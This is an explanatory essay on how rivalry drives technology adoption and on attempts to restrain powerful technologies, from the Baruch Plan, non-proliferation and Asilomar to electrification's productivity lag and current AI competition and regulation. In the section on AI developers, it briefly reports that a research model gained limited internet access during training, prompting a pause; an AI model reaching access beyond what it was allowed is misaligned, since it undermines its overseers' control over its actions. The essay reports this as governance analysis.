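Rivalry may force states to modernise without making it clear what they should try to be good at. Scholars of international relations usually answer that states should lead in new industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century and chemicals in the nineteenth, because the country that invents first earns monopoly profits until others copy it. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, calls this the leading-sector theory, but argues that lasting advantage comes from spreading a general-purpose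 technology through the whole economy, wherever it was invented.

The theories make different predictions, which Ding compared with the history of three industrial revolutions.

| Question | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When does the technology add most to growth? | Early, while the new industry is expanding | Late, after it has spread |
| Which country gains most? | The one that dominates the invention | The one that uses it most widely |
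| Where does the growth appear? | In a few new industries | Across many industries |

Ding found that diffusion was central to Britain's rise between 1780 and 1840, the United States' overtaking of Britain between 1870 and 1914, and Japan's failed challenge to the United States between 1960 and 2000. Britain had many mechanics who could install, maintain and adapt machines, while France struggled to absorb the same inventions because it had too few such people. In the period after 1870, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States trained engineers more broadly and made better use of electrical technology. After 1960, the new field of computer science helped computers to spread in the United States.

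The evidence would count against Ding if most of the growth had come early, from a few industries that the rising country monopolised, or if a country had spread a general-purpose technology widely and still fallen behind one that merely invented it. He chose cases that scholars had often used to support the leading-sector theory, which makes the test more demanding. But there are only three cases, and cause and effect are hard to separate in them. A fast-growing country can afford more machines and engineers, so wide diffusion may partly result from growth.

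Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, extended the argument to armed forces. They argue that an army can buy a generator, but reorganising around electricity takes engineers, factories and power networks. They therefore disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gap between strong and weak armies because private firms develop them and anyone can buy them. In 1904 Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was weak and it could not match how widely Britain's forces used electricity. Russia did keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, which suggests that its trouble was specific to electricity and not a general inability to adopt new weapons.

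If Ding and Dafoe are right, competition puts pressure on schools, industry and government as well as on arsenals, and a society that buys only the weapons will remain vulnerable. This may help explain the contrast between Japan and China. Koyama and colleagues quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who wrote that Japan adopted European technology wholesale, while China tried for decades to import European arms and keep its old institutions.

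### Competition among AI developers

Dafoe's argument is mainly about competition between societies over generations, whereas AI companies compete from month to month. But the same competitive pressure could act more quickly on companies, because a company that falls behind can lose customers, staff and investors much faster than a state can lose a war.

Rivalry among the leading AI developers is strong. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index within about a week of Fable's release. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. On these figures, a leading developer that stopped for six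 months while others continued could expect several of them to pass it.

That prospect makes a promise to stop alone hard to keep. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited the decision in a November statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The decision is consistent with Dafoe's argument about what happens when rivalry is strong and no agreement binds the others, but it doesn't prove that rivalry was the cause. A company might also drop such a promise because it has changed its mind about the risk, or because it wants more freedom whatever its rivals do. It would help to know whether Anthropic would restore the commitments if the other developers accepted the same ones.

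OpenAI's behaviour later in the year shows that competition does not rule out every pause. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed with new controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

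A two-week pause is short compared with even a three-month lead, and a serious accident could have harmed OpenAI more than the delay did. The company could therefore pause for its own reasons, without needing its rivals to do the same. Its experience provides little evidence about whether a developer could stop for many months without giving up too much power.

Ding's findings suggest that countries have more room to delay than companies do. If national advantage depends mainly on how widely firms and public services use AI, a country loses little when its developers release a model a few weeks late, but a developer that loses customers in those weeks may not get them back. So when company leaders argue that their country can't risk a delay, that may be truer of their companies than of the country.

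There is also some evidence that rivals can agree. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that both were withholding their methods. This was easier to agree on than a limit on training, because few parties yet had the knowledge and publishing it would have brought neither company an obvious commercial gain. The agreement may not hold for long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that same month that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

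## Have governments managed to restrain a powerful technology?

Dafoe argues that rivals can escape a race only if they agree to leave a technology alone and can enforce the agreement. Governments have tried this several times since 1945, with mixed results. Nuclear weapons spread to far fewer countries than American leaders feared in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union built up a huge biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it.

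### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal's committee, whose advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the advisers did not think inspection alone would be enough. They proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

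Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up little in the early stages. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium supplies and the secrecy of its research, and that the plan asked it to show both at the start.

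The Soviet counter-proposal put disarmament first. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and whichever side moved first would lose something it could not get back. Inspectors with enough access to prove that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would also have learned which factories and bases to attack. Stalin wanted his own bomb and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Many American officials were not worried about one either, because they expected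 their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the precision industry to catch up soon.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counter-proposal, said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. But historians know less about the Soviet side than the American one, and we can't tell from a single case which obstacle mattered most.

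### What the non-proliferation system achieved

Later agreements required less of the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to build nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and received help with civilian nuclear power. The two rivals drafted much of the treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

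In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much less to limit the number of weapons than the number of countries that had them. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

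Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s doesn't reliably show what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries had little use for such an expensive weapon, and others relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work. The treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but alliances and threats did too.

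The system depends heavily on a scarce material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, treats 25 kilograms of it in enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. Even a plant that extracted every atom would need:

25 kg ÷ 0.007 ≈ 3,600 kg of natural uranium.

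Real plants need much more, along with a lot of specialised equipment. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal the stores and check the quantities against a country's records. They cannot do this with knowledge, and Vermeer notes that when secrets leaked, nobody could get them back. Non-proliferation efforts therefore focused on material, tests and missiles.

Inspections have also failed to prevent weapons programmes, because inspectors can miss cheating and other governments may be unwilling or unable to stop the cheating they find. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. In 1997, the IAEA adopted rules that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted them. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the plutonium records did not match their measurements, but the country still left the Non-Proliferation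 Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

From the 1960s, spy satellites eased the dilemma that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers in 1972, when each could count the other's silos from orbit without sending in inspectors.

### Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biologists once restricted their own research without a treaty. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 leading researchers called for a worldwide halt to certain experiments, and laboratories complied. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that the work could resume under restrictions, which then became part of US research guidelines.

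Researchers gave up little by observing the halt, which lasted less than a year and covered a few kinds of experiment. They belonged to a small community that largely agreed on the danger. Many also depended on public grants, which a government could withhold from anyone who ignored the rules.

Vermeer contrasts this with the editing of human embryos. More people had a stake in this technology than in the experiments of 1974, and they disagreed about ethics as well as safety. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Vermeer calls this a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. But the researcher went to prison, and one known breach in several years suggests that most scientists followed the rules.

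The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention but secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By most estimates the programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected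 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The scientists at Asilomar feared an accident that could harm them too, and they gained little from a banned experiment that they could not publish. Soviet military planners expected an advantage from their weapons and suspected the Americans of cheating. They could also hide the work, because a plant that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Opposition to restraint among Soviet researchers does not fully explain the difference, since five Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar and joined its consensus.

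The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. The convention was thus easiest to keep for a country that did not much want the weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would miss violations while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Much the same dilemma had divided the two sides in 1946.

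### The RAND study of four precedents

Vermeer's study compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents for governing AI. It covers these four mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The study rates each technology on features that affect how easily governments can control it.

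| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive or difficult to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Encryption is the clearest failure of the four. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency worried that strong encryption would spread abroad and make it harder to intercept foreign messages. It reached an understanding with universities about reviewing sensitive research, but this broke down as banks and online shops began to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users still obtained it because software is easy to copy, and American companies lost sales to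 foreign competitors. Court cases on free speech also weakened the government's position, and it had dismantled most of the controls by about 2000.

The restrictions did lasting damage to security because they led engineers to weaken the encryption in products and standards so that these could be exported. As late as 2023, researchers were finding vulnerabilities linked to this practice in a radio standard used by emergency services.

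Vermeer concludes that no single precedent fits every kind of AI. If dangerous AI needs large resources and hardware that governments can track, a body like the IAEA might work. If AI poses little danger, private organisations could set its standards, as they do for the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls and suggests norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering. But Vermeer also notes that developers ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research, including many who had signed it.

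The advice on cheap and dangerous AI is the weakest part of the study. Genetic engineering looks like a successful case of restraint partly because Vermeer treats biological weapons separately, which is also why the table lists no military use for it. The Soviet biological weapons programme involved a technology that was dangerous, fairly cheap and easy to hide, and norms among scientists did not stop it. The study also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because Vermeer chose the cases for their prominence in the debate about AI.

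### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where people passed up a valuable technology because of concerns about harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might reduce global warming. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
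- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers also missed chances to make later ones cheaper.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested Covid-19 vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. They held the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

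AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. But norms can collapse quickly. After scientists broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The three cases cannot show how common restraint is. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose the promising ones. They did not collect, for comparison, a set of technologies that people pursued despite similar objections. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists many cases that nobody on the project has investigated, including airships, which may have disappeared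 largely because aeroplanes were better.

The estimated value of a technology is also a misleading measure of how tempting it was to pursue. A vaccine that arrives two months early saves many lives, but its maker may not earn much more from it. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The cases aren't evidence about arms races either, because none of these choices, including Italy's decision to close its reactors, gave a rival much military power.

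### How AI compares

The table below compares the main attempts at restraint with AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| Attempt | Was the key input scarce? | Could others see violations? | Who controlled the technology? | Did rivals share a fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Not without intrusive inspection | Governments | Not enough |
| Non-proliferation | Yes | Often | Governments | Yes, of further spread |
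| Asilomar | No | Mostly | Universities and companies | Yes, of accidents |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Rarely | Governments | Only partly |
| Encryption controls | No | Rarely | Companies and universities | No |
| Limits on advanced AI | Computer chips, for now | Partly | Mostly companies | Only partly |

In the two most successful attempts, non-proliferation and Asilomar, the participants shared a fear and had a fair chance of noticing violations. The scarcity of nuclear material also helped non-proliferation, but it wasn't enough to make the Baruch Plan succeed, and Asilomar worked without any similar scarcity.

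Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can therefore track and restrict these chips somewhat as they do uranium. A finished model is a computer file, though, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so export controls work only at certain points in the supply chain. American courts may limit what the government can do, as they did with encryption. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

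Private companies own most of the leading models, whereas governments owned the early atomic programmes. Governments can still act quickly, as events in June 2026 showed. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

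Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government was concerned about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely legal basis. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it shut off both models for everyone (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). The government soon relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

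Other developers also came under pressure. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By October the government had still not published its voluntary framework. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) regards this framework as licensing in practice.

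The episode shows that a government can stop the public from using a model that a company under its jurisdiction runs on the company's own computers. It is much weaker evidence that governments can restrain AI development. The order covered only access to two finished models, lasted less than three weeks, and could not have recalled a model people had already downloaded. Stratfor also warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors, much as the encryption controls helped foreign software companies.

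Violations of a limit on AI would be harder to spot than a nuclear test. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. New state laws should make developers' work somewhat more visible. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, taking effect at the same time, will require annual independent audits from 2028.

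These laws mainly require disclosure, so they are closer to the record-keeping in nuclear inspections than to a limit on weapons. They also cover only developers that do business in those states. In an executive order of December 2025, the US president sought to discourage state AI laws and asked for federal legislation to override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

A shared fear may be the hardest condition to meet. Zaidi and Dafoe note that everyone had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the dangers of AI may not become so obvious before governments try to control it. They add that additional nuclear weapons become less valuable once a country can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

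The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, show how much difference the strongest countries make. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work out possible rules by 2028. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026), and the governments left the question open. The 128 parties to the convention that hosts the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

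Some observers want willing countries to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and most countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw in 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian attack.

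## How long do new technologies take to change an economy?

Governments have more time to respond to a technology if its effects take decades to appear. Electricity is the usual example of a long delay. American manufacturers began running machines on electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. Any benefit towns got from public clocks also came long after they bought the first ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for electricity.

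The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos (electric generators). The first power stations were about twenty years old in 1900, as the microprocessor was in 1990.

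### From one motor to many

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructed the change from the accounts of engineers and manufacturers who took part in it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or factory. By various estimates, between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts.

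At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the machines stayed in the same places and were still driven by overhead belts.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. The General Electric works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Workers could now stop one group of machines while the others kept running, which typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so even in a favourable case the saving was small:

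0.25 × 3 per cent = 0.75 per cent of total cost.

The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. Its motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity, because each had to meet the peak demand of its own machine, while a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group.

Unit drive was worth the extra cost because it removed the shafts. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could carry heavy parts through the space where belts had hung. Roofs no longer had to support the shafting, so builders could make them lighter and add skylights. A growing firm could also extend its factory without rebuilding the power system.

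In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told fellow engineers that powering factories with electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, since these reports came from enthusiastic early users and Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors. But even a quarter of the reported gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

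The table below shows Devine's figures for the share of the power capacity driving factory machines that came from electric motors.

| Year | Electric share of capacity | Usual arrangement in electrified plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | Large motors turning the old shafts, with some group drive |
| 1909 | Nearly 25% | Mostly group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
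| 1929 | 78% | Mostly unit drive |

Nobody collected complete data on how factories arranged their motors, so Devine inferred the order of events from technical debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies. The figures for the 1920s also overstate how many machines ran on electricity, because a plant with unit drive, where each machine has its own motor, needed several times as much motor capacity for the same machines.

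### Why factories waited

Engineers were discussing the advantages of unit drive in 1895, about 25 years before it became common. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner who had paid for a steam engine, shafts and a building to hold them would lose money by scrapping them early. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

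Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 manufacturers generated the current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 power companies supplied the current for 57 per cent of that capacity. Their electricity had become substantially cheaper in real terms after about 1914 because of larger power stations and regional networks.

Toolmakers had to change their products too. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive, and an engineer complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign. Factory managers also needed help using the new equipment. From 1905 Detroit Edison, a power company, lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation free of charge.

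Electricity needed these complementary investments before it produced economic gains. They were slow partly because they depended on one another. A toolmaker had little reason to redesign a lathe for customers without electricity, and a power company had little reason to build a large station for factories that still ran on steam.

### How much did electricity contribute to the 1920s boom?

Economists often measure efficiency by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that nearly every factory used. In 1990 David had estimated that the growth of electric motors driving machinery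 on the factory floor could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

David's estimate leaves half of the boom unexplained, and some of the half he attributes to electrification may have had other causes. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Henry Ford's assembly methods were spreading in the same years, and more workers had been to high school. David and Wright think the boom was so large because these changes coincided with electrification.

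British manufacturers electrified later than American ones, and Parliament created the body that built the national grid only in 1926. But by the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British factories as in American ones. The British could buy motors and methods that Americans had spent decades developing. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before 1914 but still far below the American rate in the 1920s.

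Real wages had jumped in Britain as well, so neither electricity nor expensive labour can explain the American boom alone. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of operating with high wages, and that American schools supplied more people who could keep learning new routines. Britain also had an overvalued currency and had lost export markets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of schooling.

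The British case also shows that forty years is not a natural delay for new technologies. In the United States, the delay was about forty years if counted from the first factory motor, but less than ten if counted from the arrival of cheap power. Forecasters who apply the electrical timetable to AI have to decide which event in AI corresponds to 1883, and that choice can change their forecast by decades.

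David and Wright themselves warned against using the history of electricity to predict when computers would raise productivity. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, as the comparison had led many people to hope, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes time that employees could have spent making things. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this can distort productivity statistics. When a firm buys a machine, national accounts record an investment. When it spends the same money on retraining staff or developing new procedures, the accounts usually record only a cost, although the firm has also acquired something of lasting value.

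Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In the second year, it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work. In the third year, those ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the work | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
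| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, from 100 units to 90, and then rises by 28 per cent, to 115. The workers are no less productive in the second year, because they make 90 units of goods and also develop a new way of working worth at least the 10 units they gave up. On a graph, measured productivity is shaped roughly like a letter J. Official figures understate growth while firms are making these hidden investments, and overstate it later when the investments raise output.

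Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the idea to American data and calculated that, by the end of 2017, total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures once they counted the hidden investments accompanying computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of these investments partly from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm with valuable skills and procedures. But investors also pay more for a firm that faces little competition or whose prospects they overrate, so the estimate is less certain than its precision implies.

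The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that doesn't work very well, since we would expect flat productivity in that case as well as during a period of heavy hidden investment. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence that firms are retraining people and changing procedures, and that those firms later do better than similar firms that bought the same equipment without making those changes.

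### How quickly technologies reach other countries

Most countries did not invent the technologies they use, so they also had to wait for those technologies to arrive. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The date of first use is often unknown, so they inferred it from how use grew afterwards. Use of a technology rises steeply soon after it arrives and then levels off, so a country where use is still rising fast probably adopted it recently.

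The average has stayed fairly stable as researchers have revised the method and added data. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put it at 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. Nineteenth-century inventions such as the railway and the telegraph often took many decades to arrive, whereas computers, mobile phones and the internet sometimes took less than a decade. The data may exaggerate this trend, because an invention from 1990 that will take sixty years to spread has not yet done so and is less likely to be counted as an important technology. But the delay has fallen a lot, and cheaper transport and communication are an obvious explanation.

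A technology can be available in a country without being used much. The working paper found that developing economies use new technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. AI's adoption lag, in Comin and Hobijn's sense, is close to zero, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. But David's forty years were the time between first use and a large effect, in a country that had electricity from the start. AI could therefore still take a long time to have a large effect, despite its short adoption lag.

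### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would also take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that such technologies can transform a society, but reject the view of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

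Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent methods, developers turn them into products, individuals decide to use the products, and organisations and laws change in the ways needed for the products to have much effect. The first stage may move very fast without speeding up the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

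That example explains why hospitals are cautious, but it is weak evidence about current AI, which is far more capable than the sepsis tool. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that hospitals will still want evidence for each new system and that gathering it takes time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers not to treat disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 as support for their thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. The thesis is about the gap between capability and social outcomes, so only figures on use and results can test it.

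Their emphasis has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They chart other views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. They use the term "technological determinists" for people who expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think both groups neglect the question of how institutions should change.

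Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. They treat this delay as a starting point for asking whether regulators could make trials quicker without making them less safe. Asking how to shorten delays seems a better use of the history than forecasting how many decades the transition will take. Detroit Edison sped up the adoption of electric motors by lending them out and sending engineers, and Britain built most of its grid within a few years after Parliament acted.

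### Could AI avoid electricity's delays?

Critics think the comparison with electricity underestimates AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. There are better reasons to expect AI to spread faster.

Most firms already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to install motors and wiring, and often a generator, to use electricity. The electric share of factory power more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, as power companies expanded, which suggests that supply had been a serious obstacle. But many manufacturers with plenty of electricity kept their line shafts for years, so having computers and internet connections would not by itself remove the delay in adopting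 AI.

Unlike the electric motor, AI can also help firms reorganise around it. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. This could greatly reduce the cost of reorganising, at least for work done on computers. It would help less where the obstacle is a licensing rule, a union agreement or a manager who doesn't want to lose a department.

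The most radical possibility is that firms will not need to reorganise at all. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI systems that would work like remote employees, using the same email, documents and software as everyone else. A firm could give such a system a job without changing how the rest of the firm works.

At first sight this resembles the least useful stage of electrification, when owners replaced the steam engine and left the shafts in place. The difference is in how much money was at stake. Fuel was at most about 3 per cent of a manufacturer's costs, so saving a quarter of it hardly mattered. Pay for labour makes up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so the same proportional saving would be far larger:

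0.25 × 50 per cent = 12.5 per cent.

An AI system that directly replaces workers could have a large effect even in a badly organised firm, and the firm could gain more by reorganising later. But the system would have to do the whole job reliably. If it handles only the easier tasks, the firm must still reorganise its work to settle who does the rest and who checks the results.

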